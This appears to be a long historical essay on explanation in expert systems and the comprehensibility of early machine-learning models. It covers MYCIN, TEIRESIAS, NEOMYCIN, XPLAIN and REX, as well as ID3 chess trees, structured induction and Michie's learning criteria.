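A physician has a blood culture containing an unknown organism. She has entered into MYCIN that it is Gram-negative and rod-shaped, so Rule 009, which requires a round organism, fails. Rule 003 could help identify the organism, but it requires the organism's category, which Rule 037 can supply. If the organism is a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, Rule 037 supports Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.8. MYCIN has no information yet about where the patient caught the infection, so it prompts the physician for this.

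| Goal | Rule that needed it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the organism | None (main goal) | Rule 009 failed; Rule 003 in progress |
| Gram stain | Rule 009 | Negative, from the physician |
| Shape | Rule 009 | Rod, from the physician |
| Category of the organism | Rule 003 | Rule 037 in progress |
| Need for oxygen | Rule 037 | Grows with or without it (0.8), from Rule 027 |
| Infection caught in hospital? | Rule 037 | Waiting for the physician |

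Instead of answering, the physician can type WHY. The program then prints the rule that needed the answer in English. It first gives the purpose, which here is to find the organism's category, and then lists the three conditions already established, the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow. If she types WHY again, the program moves up to Rule 003 and explains that the category will help to identify the organism. She can repeat the command until she reaches the main goal of the consultation.

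The HOW command traces the reasoning down the tree. If the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 027 and its certainty of 0.8. If she asks the same about the Gram stain, MYCIN replies that she provided the result herself and gives the number of the question. Every line of reasoning ends at a rule or at something the physician entered.

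Suppose she answers that the patient caught the infection at home. The weakest condition of Rule 037 has a certainty of 0.8, so MYCIN concludes that the organism belongs to Enterobacteriaceae with a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

After a consultation, physicians could type questions in ordinary English, including questions about conclusions that MYCIN had not reached. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program found the only rule that could have identified it, Rule 033, which required a round organism. This one was a rod. Answering took little understanding of language. The program used a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns to classify each question, then filled in the blanks of a prepared answer.

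These explanations closely matched MYCIN's reasoning because the program composed them from the same rules and records that had produced its advice. Each explanation covered only one case, so it could not describe how MYCIN behaved across many patients.

### From a debugging command to TEIRESIAS

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a programmer's tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an account by members of the MYCIN project, describes how Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE to help him find errors. It displayed the rule the program was using, written in LISP, MYCIN's programming language. At a weekly meeting, the group recognised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. They wrote the translator, and when the first journal article about MYCIN appeared in 1973, showing the current rule in English was the only explanation the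 program could give.

In the same year, G. Anthony Gorry published an essay that greatly influenced the group. His team at MIT had built a program for acute kidney failure using decision analysis, which weighs the probabilities and values of possible outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought decision analysis could not be the sole basis of a program to help clinicians. He wanted a program to explain its actions in terms a physician could understand, and to identify the facts and steps behind a conclusion so that an expert could correct them. He also wanted users to be able to find out easily what information it had about a subject. Printing the current rule did much less than this.

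Randall Davis, who joined the project soon afterwards, replaced RULE with WHY and added HOW and the history tree. This work became part of his thesis program, TEIRESIAS, which helped experts correct and extend MYCIN's rules. An expert who disagreed with a conclusion could use the explanations to trace it to a particular rule, then change that rule or add a missing one. TEIRESIAS also summarized groups of rules. For example, most rules that identify *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* use the site of the culture, the Gram stain or the organism's shape. If an expert entered a new rule without one of the usual conditions, the summary could reveal a possible omission.

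A literal record of MYCIN's reasoning was the right thing to show experts looking for mistakes, because they needed to see the steps the program actually took, including the bad ones. They already knew the medicine, so they could judge whether a rule made sense without further explanation.

### What one rule left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and had trouble with one of the system's simplest rules, which was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He understood all the words but not why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), he recalls writing an essay about this puzzle in April 1975.

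The problem became more serious when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, reports that MYCIN treated WHY as a request for the rule that used a fact and the goal that rule served. A student might instead want to know why the rule was true, or why the program was considering that goal. MYCIN lacked the information to answer either question.

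The rule that Clancey examined most closely was Rule 543. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, gives it with all its certainty factors. It has four conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. The only evidence available is circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is taking corticosteroids.

If all four hold, the rule supports *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1) as possible causes.

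The most obvious omission from Rule 543 is the connection between steroids and these bacteria. Steroids weaken the body's immune response, so organisms that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Clancey called such reasons support knowledge. MYCIN could apply the rule without this knowledge because the connection is the same for every patient.

The rule also leaves out how its terms relate to other medical concepts, which Clancey called structural knowledge. The three organisms are all Gram-negative rods and unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that lower a patient's resistance to infection. A student who knew this could connect Rule 543 with other rules that have the same basis, such as one about a low white blood cell count. But MYCIN's rules did not include these relations, or even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

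The third omission was strategy. MYCIN tests the rule's conditions in the order given, so it establishes that there is meningitis before it tests whether bacteria are the cause. The rule's writers chose this order to follow a sensible plan of moving from general diagnoses to specific ones, but the program had no statement of the plan that it could show to a student.

Sometimes there was no medical reason for the order of MYCIN's questions. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and each rule was numbered when someone entered it. If no other rule intervened, MYCIN would ask about alcohol before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543. A student who copied this order as if it were an expert's strategy would be learning an arbitrary result of the numbering.

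Conditions that looked alike in print could have different purposes. Rule 535 requires the patient to be an alcoholic and over 17. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a young child has a drinking problem, and is not evidence about which bacteria are responsible. The certainty factors were also hard to interpret because, according to Clancey, they combined the strength of the evidence for a cause with the importance of considering that cause when choosing a treatment. A reader could see that *E. coli* had 0.4 and *Pseudomonas* 0.1, but not how much of the difference came from the strength of the evidence.

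### A trace and a justification

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands gave users a trace, a record of the steps the program took. Clancey's students also needed a justification, a reason to think those steps were sound. For example, when the tetracycline rule is applied to a six-year-old, the trace is that the patient is under eight and the rule therefore excludes the drug. The justification is that tetracycline accumulates in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth.

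A physician who knows the justification for the rule can tell when to break it. If an infection might kill the child and tetracycline is the best available treatment, stained teeth are an acceptable harm. The rule alone doesn't indicate whether the danger is cosmetic or fatal.

Collecting the missing justifications was difficult. Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why rules they believed and followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. A causal explanation also has no natural end. Someone can ask how tetracycline gets into the teeth, then how it binds to calcium, then how chemical bonds work. Clancey observed that people are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches an idea they already understand, such as that a drug should not damage a patient's appearance.

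Clancey therefore tried explaining rules by relating them to more general ideas. The rule about white blood cells goes directly from a low count to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. In his fuller version, a low count means weakened immunity, which exposes the patient to organisms already in the body, and the three bacteria are among these organisms. He also wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as parts of a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and produces symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, the program explained that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

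These explanations were more informative than the rules, but they did not describe how MYCIN reached its diagnosis. Clancey considered rewriting the rules so that the program would reason through the steps of infection, but he argued against it because physicians often cannot observe how an organism entered the body. They make the diagnosis first, from weaker associations, and then work out the likely route. A causal account can show that a diagnosis makes sense even if nobody used it to reach that diagnosis.

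An explanation can also be useful without being true. Clancey mentions that the idea of bacteria eating glucose helped medical students remember that a low glucose level in spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis, although biologists had discredited this explanation.

### Making the strategy explicit in NEOMYCIN

Clancey and Reed Letsinger responded to these problems by reorganising MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN. Davis had already written a few rules, which he called meta-rules, about how to use other rules. One of them, for pelvic abscesses, put rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention Gram-positive rods. The general principle is to consider common causes first, but the meta-rule contained only its application to pelvic abscesses.

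NEOMYCIN stated such principles in general terms and stored the medical facts separately. Its meta-rule for pursuing unusual causes of a suspected disease came after the one for common causes. When the suspected disease was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up the unusual causes, including Gram-negative rods, in its classification of diseases and investigated them. It then asked whether the patient had lowered resistance to infection before asking about details such as the white blood cell count.

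A program that uses meta-rules to choose its questions can explain a question by its place in the diagnostic strategy, for example that it has finished with the common causes and is now considering the unusual ones. The explanation is faithful because the program used those same meta-rules to choose the question. But a meta-rule translated into English is not a useful explanation, because it contains only general terms such as "unusual causes", so the explanation routine has to fill in the disease and the organisms from the current case.

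Some choices remained unexplained. Clancey had no theoretical reason for part of the order of the meta-rules. None of the systems he compared in the article stored support knowledge, so a user who asked why steroids make certain infections more likely would still get no answer.

Clancey reconsidered some of this work in 1993. He still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound, but he now saw a drawback to making everything explicit. A general instruction to ask broad questions first applies in many situations. If a programmer replaces it with the exact conditions in which it helps, such as a hurried physician and a rare finding, the program needs more data and may not apply the instruction where it would have been useful. Clancey also no longer regarded a justification as an objective proof that a rule is correct. Because people can give many different reasons for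 or against the same rule, he thought a justification should record what had gone wrong when the previous version of the rule was used.

### Keeping the reasons in XPLAIN

William Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) traces the problem of support knowledge to the way people write programs. It compares an expert system to a person following a cake recipe, who can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Likewise, a programmer uses medical reasons when writing a program, but the finished program runs without them, so they never enter the code.

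Swartout's example was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that helped physicians set doses of digitalis. This drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but even a slightly excessive dose can be poisonous. In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the program and say aloud any questions they had. He answered the questions himself and recorded the conversations. Some people asked how the program had calculated a figure, and the program could explain this by translating its code into English. One person asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the code did not contain this kind of explanation.

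A programmer could write such reasons in advance as fixed text. But if someone later changed the code and forgot to change the text, the program would give a convincing explanation of something it no longer did. Swartout wanted the explanations and the program to come from the same source.

XPLAIN therefore used an automatic programmer, a program that writes another program. It drew on two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contained medical facts, for instance that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its rhythm. The domain principles contained methods, such as how to allow for a condition that makes a drug more dangerous.

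The automatic programmer started with a general goal, such as giving digitalis safely, and broke it into smaller goals until it could write code for them. To allow for sensitivity to the drug, it applied the relevant principle to the facts about potassium and calcium. The finished advisor checked each level in a separate step and reduced the dose if necessary. XPLAIN recorded how it had derived each step. When a user asked why the advisor checked calcium, XPLAIN could use this record to trace the check back to the danger shared by digitalis and high calcium.

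XPLAIN's justifications were firmly connected to the program because XPLAIN had used the same reasons to produce the code. The system was also easier to change. Swartout expected most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis to work for other drugs if someone supplied the facts about those drugs. But a false fact in the domain model would lead to both a faulty program and a matching explanation, so their agreement did not guarantee that either was right. Developers also had to build the system this way from the beginning. Swartout re-implemented major portions of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, and a hospital could not simply attach XPLAIN to an ordinary expert system.

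XPLAIN did not deal with misunderstandings about words. One person in the 1979 trial hesitated when the program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable. The patient's kidney function was abnormal but not changing, so the correct answer was "stable". The user could easily have taken "stable" to mean "normal", and an error like this could affect the dose even if every rule was correct.

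The Explainable Expert Systems project extended Swartout's approach. *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* (Neches, Swartout and Moore, 1985) argued that unrecorded design knowledge made systems hard for users to understand and hard for developers to maintain. The later system, described in *Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore, 1991), could justify its actions, explain its general strategies, and describe its terminology. Describing terminology addressed a kind of confusion that XPLAIN had not. The project was part of a large computing programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

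### Fitting an explanation to the user

Even a correct justification can be useless to someone who does not understand its terms, or tedious to someone who already knows them. Jerold Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that adjusted the amount of detail in its explanations. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* illustrates the method with a chain of causes leading from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones.

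The user gives their level of expertise from 1 to 10. Each concept in the chain has a complexity score and an importance score. The program mentions a concept if its complexity is between the user's level and two points above it. It also mentions any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's level, and it always includes the two ends of the chain. If the user asks for more detail, the program raises the upper limit on complexity by another two points.

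| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 3, more detail | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid gland | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule) | 9 | 1 | No | No | No |
| More active bone-dissolving cells | 8 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
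| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At level 3, the explanation is that the overactive gland causes high calcium in the blood, which causes kidney stones. At level 6, high calcium in the blood would be too simple to mention, but the program still includes it because it is important.

The short version leaves out steps without adding any, so it is still faithful to the chain, but it can make the conclusion seem more certain than it is. The links in the example have certainty factors of 0.9, 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying them, as in a chain of MYCIN rules, gives about 0.22. A beginner can't tell this from reading that one thing causes another, which causes a third. The scores are another weakness, because the system's builder has to assign them by hand, and a physician can be an expert on kidneys and a beginner on hormones.

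Wallis and Shortliffe also distinguished between reasoning from cause to effect and reasoning from effect to cause. In their example, an unborn baby's red blood cells are breaking down, which releases a pigment called bilirubin into the surrounding fluid. The breakdown almost certainly raises the level of bilirubin, but a high level is weaker evidence of the breakdown, because blood from the mother can also raise it. The prototype therefore explained how the disease leads to the finding and then listed the other possible causes. This explains an uncertain diagnosis better than a bare rule with a certainty factor, because the physician learns which alternatives to check.

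### A separate line of explanation

The systems so far kept some connection between an explanation and the process that had produced the advice, or at least the knowledge behind it. Michael Wick and William Thompson deliberately loosened this connection. They introduced their approach in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) and developed it in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). They argued that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it, because the explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps.

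Their program, REX, treated explanation as a separate problem. After the expert system solved the original problem, REX used additional knowledge of the subject to construct an argument for the same conclusion. The argument could present the evidence in a different order and include reasons that the expert system had never used.

A reconstructed explanation could make a meningitis diagnosis easier to follow. An expert system might test dozens of rules, abandon several possibilities, and reach *E. coli* through the weighted sum of many small pieces of evidence. A trace would include the dead ends and the order in which the programmer had entered the rules. A reconstructed explanation could simply be that the patient takes steroids, which weaken immunity, so *E. coli* from the patient's own body has probably caused the infection. A physician could check each of these claims against medical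 knowledge.

People explain their own conclusions in much the same way. Clancey observed that physicians use causal arguments to confirm diagnoses they reached by other means. Hoffman's psychologist described a more complicated method than his ratings suggested. A listener may learn a lot from such an account about why a conclusion is reasonable and still misunderstand how the speaker reached it.

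A program's reconstructed explanation can hide a fault. For example, the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk might recommend sending home a young patient who has asthma. A trace would show that asthma had lowered the estimated risk, and a physician could object. A separate explainer with sound medical knowledge would not treat asthma as protective, but it might find that young people usually recover from pneumonia and give the patient's youth as the reason. Every statement in that explanation would be true, and the physician would have no way to discover that the recommendation depended on a mistake.

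If the explainer could find no good argument for the advice, that would be a warning that something was wrong with it. A second program with its own knowledge can thus provide an independent check, but only on whether the conclusion is defensible, and a faulty process sometimes produces defensible conclusions. The less of the original reasoning the explainer receives, the less its success reveals about that reasoning.

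How faithfully an explanation must describe the program's reasoning therefore depends on what the reader will do with it. The MYCIN researchers listed understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion among the reasons for wanting explanations. Someone debugging a system needs the trace, even if it is hard to read. A student can learn more medicine from a clear causal argument that the program never used. When the goal is acceptance or persuasion, being convincing can conflict with being faithful, because a smooth argument may lead a physician to trust a program that does not deserve it. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for the treatment they give, so they need to know whether the explanation describes the program's reasoning or only defends its advice.

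## What did early machine learning mean by a comprehensible model?

Physicians could understand MYCIN's rules because people had written them, but writing rules was slow. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, considered one working rule per person per day adequate progress, and attributed the slow pace to experts' difficulty in describing their own reasoning. To avoid interviewing experts about their rules, machine-learning researchers proposed that experts supply examples with the right answers, as they would when teaching an apprentice, and that a program derive the rules. But people might not be able to understand rules that a program had written.

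Ryszard Michalski, who led a group at the University of Illinois, set out a "comprehensibility postulate" in *A theory and methodology of inductive learning* (1983). It required a program to express what it learns in symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same cases. Each part of a description should be a single "chunk" of information that a person can put directly into ordinary language. As a rough guide, he recommended joining only a few conditions with "and", using at most one level of brackets, and avoiding recursion, in which a definition refers to itself. He accepted that people might dispute the exact limits.

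Donald Michie, who ran a machine-learning laboratory in Edinburgh, describes a comparison of learned rules with an expert's in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985). Researchers described 307 diseased soybean plants, covering 19 diseases, by 35 properties each and had a program derive rules for diagnosis. On 376 new plants, the learned rules were right more than 99 per cent of the time. Rules that the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen had worked out with the researchers were right 83 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent after he did more work on them. He then adopted the program's rules as his own reference material. Michie concluded that a readable set of rules is a useful product even if nobody runs it on a computer. His student Shapiro thought the soybean rules were reasonably easy to follow but not ideal.

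### A correct tree that a chess master could not read

Chess endgames suited this research well. With only a few pieces on the board, a computer could work out the right answer for every position, so researchers knew exactly how accurate a learned model was. Strong players could judge whether the model made sense.

In 1978 Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor at Stanford, tried an exercise that Michie had set his students there. The program he wrote became ID3. Like CART, it builds a decision tree by choosing one split at a time, but it measures the disorder in a group by entropy, a quantity from information theory. To handle large collections of examples, ID3 starts with a small working set and builds a tree that classifies it correctly. It then looks for exceptions among the other examples, adds them to the working set and builds a new tree from scratch. A hard problem can take about 20 rounds.

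Quinlan applied ID3 to chess positions with a king and rook against a king and knight. The task was to decide whether the side with the rook had a move that guaranteed it could capture the knight or give checkmate on its next turn. Quinlan devised 49 input variables and trained ID3 on 715 positions. The resulting tree had 177 nodes (questions and final groups). ID3 built it in 34 seconds, and the tree ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months.

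According to Michie, when a chess master saw the tree, it was "just a total blackout". Shapiro and Tim Niblett, another of Michie's students, had the same experience with other endgames, and so did engineers who used the method to find faults in circuit boards. Michie does not report how many people looked at the trees or how anyone tested their understanding, so this is an informal observation. But he thought the problem serious enough to warn against using such programs to control nuclear power stations.

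### The human window

Michie had a theory about which programs people could understand. His *Human Window on the World* (1985) begins with a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977 for the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson's computer had worked backwards through all four million positions and stored the best move for each. Two chess masters in the audience played the queen's side against the program and could not beat it, although that side should win. They also could not learn from the program why its moves were good, because it had only a table of moves.

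A program at the opposite extreme stores very little and calculates thousands of positions before every move, and nobody can follow that either. People remember a lot and calculate slowly. A chess master, by Michie's estimate, knows more than 50,000 patterns but looks at few continuations. Michie used the term "human window" for the programs between the two extremes that balance memory and calculation in a way that suits a human brain. A person can follow such a program and check it mentally.

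Quinlan's tree shows that a moderate balance between size and computation is not enough to make a model comprehensible. The tree was tiny compared with Thompson's table, and classifying a position took only a short series of questions. However, ID3 had chosen the questions for how well they separated the examples, and together they did not form a plan or threat that a player would recognise.

### Structured induction

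Shapiro's remedy was to break the problem into parts that players already had names for. His main test was the endgame of king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the pawn one step from becoming a queen. The program had to decide which of the 209,718 such positions White wins. ID3 built a single tree of 83 nodes from 36 simple input variables. Michie calls this tree "an end-game theory for Martians" in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*.

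For the structured version, the researchers showed an expert a position and asked what he needed to know to judge it. They added his answers to a list and repeated the question with more positions until the list stopped growing. Some items were plain facts about the board that a programmer could write a test for, such as whether Black controlled the square where the pawn would become a queen. Others were chess concepts that the expert could recognise but not fully define, such as a good delayed skewer threat (a skewer attacks a piece that must move and so exposes another behind it). For each of these concepts, he supplied examples, ID3 derived a small tree, and the researchers repeated the questioning one level down.

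The result was nine small trees on four levels, one for the whole problem and eight for named concepts. In the top tree, White wins if it can safely capture the rook. Otherwise White wins only if all four of these are absent:

- a simple way for Black to delay the pawn
- a black piece controlling the queening square
- a stalemate of the white king
- a good delayed skewer threat

A reader who wants to know what counts as a simple delay can look at the tree for that concept.

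Shapiro's trees classified the positions correctly, as the single tree had, and used the same 36 variables. They were easier to read because of the eight concepts and the way these fitted together, both of which a person had supplied. According to Michie, endgame specialists who questioned the system felt that it understood this small domain better than they did. Michie promoted the method and was reporting impressions.

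The method also needed an expert's time. Michie wrote that companies could secure that time by writing the hours into a contract but universities could not, and he thought this was why academic researchers had mostly ignored structured induction. Companies used it to build some large systems, including a Swedish program that advised on value-added tax and had more than 150 modules and about 3,000 rules. An assessor could read any one module, but 3,000 rules are too many to take in as a whole.

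Better input variables could make a program's decision trees more accurate but still leave them unreadable if the program had no names for larger ideas. Michie and Michael Bain tested this on the task of recognising illegal chess positions with only a white king, a white rook and a black king. Decision trees that used only the six coordinates of the pieces did no better than always answering "legal", which was 67 per cent accurate. When the researchers added the 15 differences between pairs of coordinates, accuracy rose to about 98 per cent, but each tree had 40 to 50 nodes and was opaque. An earlier experiment had used inductive logic programming, which learns rules about relations between objects, such as two pieces being on the same square. Its best set of rules was 91 per cent accurate, and its rules were short and clear.

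### Michie's three criteria

In a conference paper of 1988, Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate them as follows:

- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** the program also provides what it has learned in symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than a person who has only studied the training data.

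A neural network can meet the weak criterion. Quinlan's chess tree met the strong criterion because a tree is symbolic, even though no player could use it. Only the ultra-strong criterion requires researchers to test whether people can use the model.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion in the following thirty years. Muggleton had worked on structured induction in Edinburgh. His team defined comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after briefly studying a program.

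In December 2016, 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück took the test. All knew some logic and some Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The students saw facts about an invented chemistry and examples of pairs that did or did not count as "exothermic". The hidden rule had the same structure as "X is a grandparent of Y", but with meaningless names, so that students could not rely on what they knew about families.

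One group of 22 students studied the examples, tried to write down the rule, and answered seven questions about new cases. They then saw the rules that the program Metagol had learned from the same examples, and answered seven similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task instead before seeing Metagol's rules. Only one student in the first group worked out the correct rule, and the researchers left this student out of the scores.

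| Group | Average score from examples alone (out of 7) | Average score with the learned rules (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Studied the examples first | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules straight away | Not tested | 4.33 |

The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant, so practice with the examples may not explain the improvement. The low first score is hard to interpret because many students probably chose not to guess. Five of the seven questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have given about 2.5. The experiment shows that a learning program can meet Michie's criterion when the rule is short, the rule is exactly right, and the readers know the notation.

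Learned rules can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021), Lun Ai and colleagues taught people a simple two-player game. Compared with people who taught themselves, those given learned rules did better if the rules were within certain limits of complexity and worse if they were not. In a 2025 paper, also titled *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai and colleagues used a language model to translate learned programs into plain English. They found no significant improvement in people's performance and suggested that the long explanations may have overwhelmed readers on simple problems.

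### Pruning a tree and turning it into rules

Most researchers could not get an expert to help restructure a model, but any of them could make a tree smaller. In the CART book, Breiman and his colleagues wanted trees to give insight into the data as well as accurate predictions. Their pruning method gives each tree a cost:

cost = errors + α × number of final groups

The number α is the penalty for each group. The tree for the 168 cardiac-arrest patients splits first on heart rhythm, then on the response to defibrillation or to drugs. If it predicts the more common outcome in each of its four groups, it makes 5 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 9 errors.

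| Tree | Final groups | Errors | Cheapest when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All splits | 4 | 9 | 0 (tied with the next tree) |
| Without the split on response to drugs | 3 | 9 | between 0 and 6 |
| Split on rhythm only | 2 | 15 | between 6 and 9 |
| No splits | 1 | 24 | above 9 |

At each stage, CART cuts the branch whose removal adds the fewest errors per group eliminated. The first cut removes the split on drugs and adds no errors, because the tree predicts "not revived" on both sides of it. The program then estimates each tree's errors on new cases. The book recommends the smallest tree whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest, so readers get a simpler tree if it is about as accurate.

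An error count leaves out some useful information. Paramedics revived none of the 100 patients on one side of the split on drugs and two of the 33 on the other. A paramedic deciding whether to continue might want to know that, but pruning removes the split because it never changes the prediction.

In *Simplifying decision trees* (1987), Quinlan wrote that accurate trees are often too complex for experts to understand, and he doubted whether such an opaque structure counts as knowledge. He compared CART's method for simplifying trees with three others. One of them, pessimistic pruning, needs no cases beyond the training data. It adds half an error for each leaf to allow for the tree fitting that data too closely. It then replaces a branch with a single leaf if the leaf's corrected error count is no more than one standard error above the branch's.

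For patients with fibrillation or tachycardia, the branch makes 7 errors across two groups, or 8 after correction, with a standard error of about 2.5. A single group would make 13 errors, or 13.5 after correction. This is more than 10.5, the sum of the branch's corrected errors and the standard error, so the branch stays. For the other patients, the corrected figures are 3 errors for the branch and 2.5 for a single group, so the split on drugs is removed.

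Another of Quinlan's methods turns the tree into rules. Each path from the top to a final group becomes one rule. The program drops conditions that a statistical test finds irrelevant, and then drops rules that the set can do without. One path in the full tree gives the rule "if the rhythm was neither fibrillation nor tachycardia, and drugs brought no improvement, predict no revival." Among patients with other rhythms, the two whom the paramedics revived had both improved after drugs. If the response to drugs made no difference, this would still happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time. That is too often for a test at the 5 per cent level, so the program drops the condition about drugs. After similar steps, all four paths reduce to one rule and a default:

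*If the rhythm was fibrillation or tachycardia and the patient improved after defibrillation, predict revival. Otherwise predict no revival.*

This makes the same predictions as the full tree, with the same nine errors. Rules can be shorter than a tree because every path in a tree starts with the same question, even for cases where the answer does not matter.

In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) used the AQ15 program to learn rules in three medical domains, and these rules were as accurate as human experts. The researchers could simplify the rules by removing large parts of them without losing accuracy, provided that the program accepted approximate matches between a patient and a rule.

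### Size as a measure of comprehensibility

Researchers advertised comprehensibility as a feature of their programs. Clark and Niblett (1989) listed it among the keywords of *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* and designed the program to produce simple, comprehensible rules. Testing whether readers understood a model took far more effort than measuring its size, which Bibal and Frénay's 2016 survey, *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, describes as one of the most common measures. Researchers counted the nodes in a tree, or the rules and conditions in a set. Some took a limit of about seven from the psychologist George Miller's work on how many items people can handle at once. A program could also minimise size, just as varimax could maximise a formula for simple structure in factor analysis. But researchers could not use size to compare different kinds of model, such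 as a tree and a neural network.

Some evidence supported using a rule's size to measure how comprehensible it was. For a public contest in 1994, Donald Michie and colleagues drew up twenty toy trains, ten eastbound and ten westbound, and challenged people to write a program that could find a rule to tell them apart. They measured each rule's size by counting its symbols. Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist, gave people such rules and found that larger ones generally seemed more complex to them and took them longer to apply. Her experiments were unpublished and still in progress when Donald Michie described them.

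The same contest also shows a weakness of preferring short rules. The organisers had classified the trains with a 19-symbol rule, but the winning program found a 16-symbol rule that fitted all twenty trains. A reader could understand the shorter rule perfectly and still be wrong about how the organisers had classified the trains.

In *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery* (1999), Pedro Domingos accepted that people may want simple models for their own sake, though he argued that they really want models they can understand. He rejected a separate idea that also often went by the name of Occam's razor, that the simpler of two models that fit the data equally well will usually predict new cases better. Part of his evidence came from Geoffrey Webb, who in 1996 had added branches to finished decision trees in regions with no training cases. The more complex trees fitted the training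 data exactly as before but generally made fewer errors on new cases. If Domingos is right, researchers cannot rely on a search for accuracy to produce readable models and have to aim for readability separately.

Michael Pazzani objected in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is all that matters. Bibal and Frénay report that later authors considered this still true in 2011. They also cite Alex Freitas, who pointed out that medical experts may reject a three-node tree as too simple to believe. The number of nodes also doesn't reflect what the conditions in a tree mean.

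In an earlier experiment, run by Muggleton and colleagues in April 2016, 78 students answered questions about short logic programs for four family relationships. A program for "great-grandparent" needs eight rules if it mentions only mothers and fathers, but three if it first defines "parent". The shorter version helped only in the hardest condition, where it raised scores by about 1.6 points out of 7. That is a large difference, but the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.09). "Ancestor" takes at most four rules, but its definition is recursive. Students scored lowest on "ancestor", and only 32 could name the relationship, compared with 54 for "great-grandparent". Every student did "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have contributed, but the result fits Michalski's advice to avoid recursion.

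Students who could name a relationship also answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. The names may have helped them answer, or the students who understood the program may have found both tasks easier. Asking students to think of a name first did not raise their scores.

### Kodratoff's manifesto and the 1995 workshop

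By the 1990s, machine-learning researchers were mostly comparing programs by accuracy. Muggleton and colleagues say this was because accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, and that definitions of the field came to mention only accuracy as a result. In 1994 Yves Kodratoff published a three-page article, "The comprehensibility manifesto", in the journal *AI Communications*. Bibal and Frénay cite it for the view that researchers often need to measure a model's interpretability as well as its accuracy.

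The following year, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Montreal included a workshop on comprehensibility in machine learning. Maarten van Someren proposed there that a system should have two connected parts, one for solving problems and one for communicating with people, each with its own way of representing knowledge. The proposal resembles Wick and Thompson's separate explainer for expert systems and has the same weakness, because the version people read may differ from the one that produces the answers. But a division of this kind was hard to avoid for neural networks, and at the same workshop Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik presented a way to extract a readable description from a trained network.

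## How did researchers work out what a trained neural network had learned?

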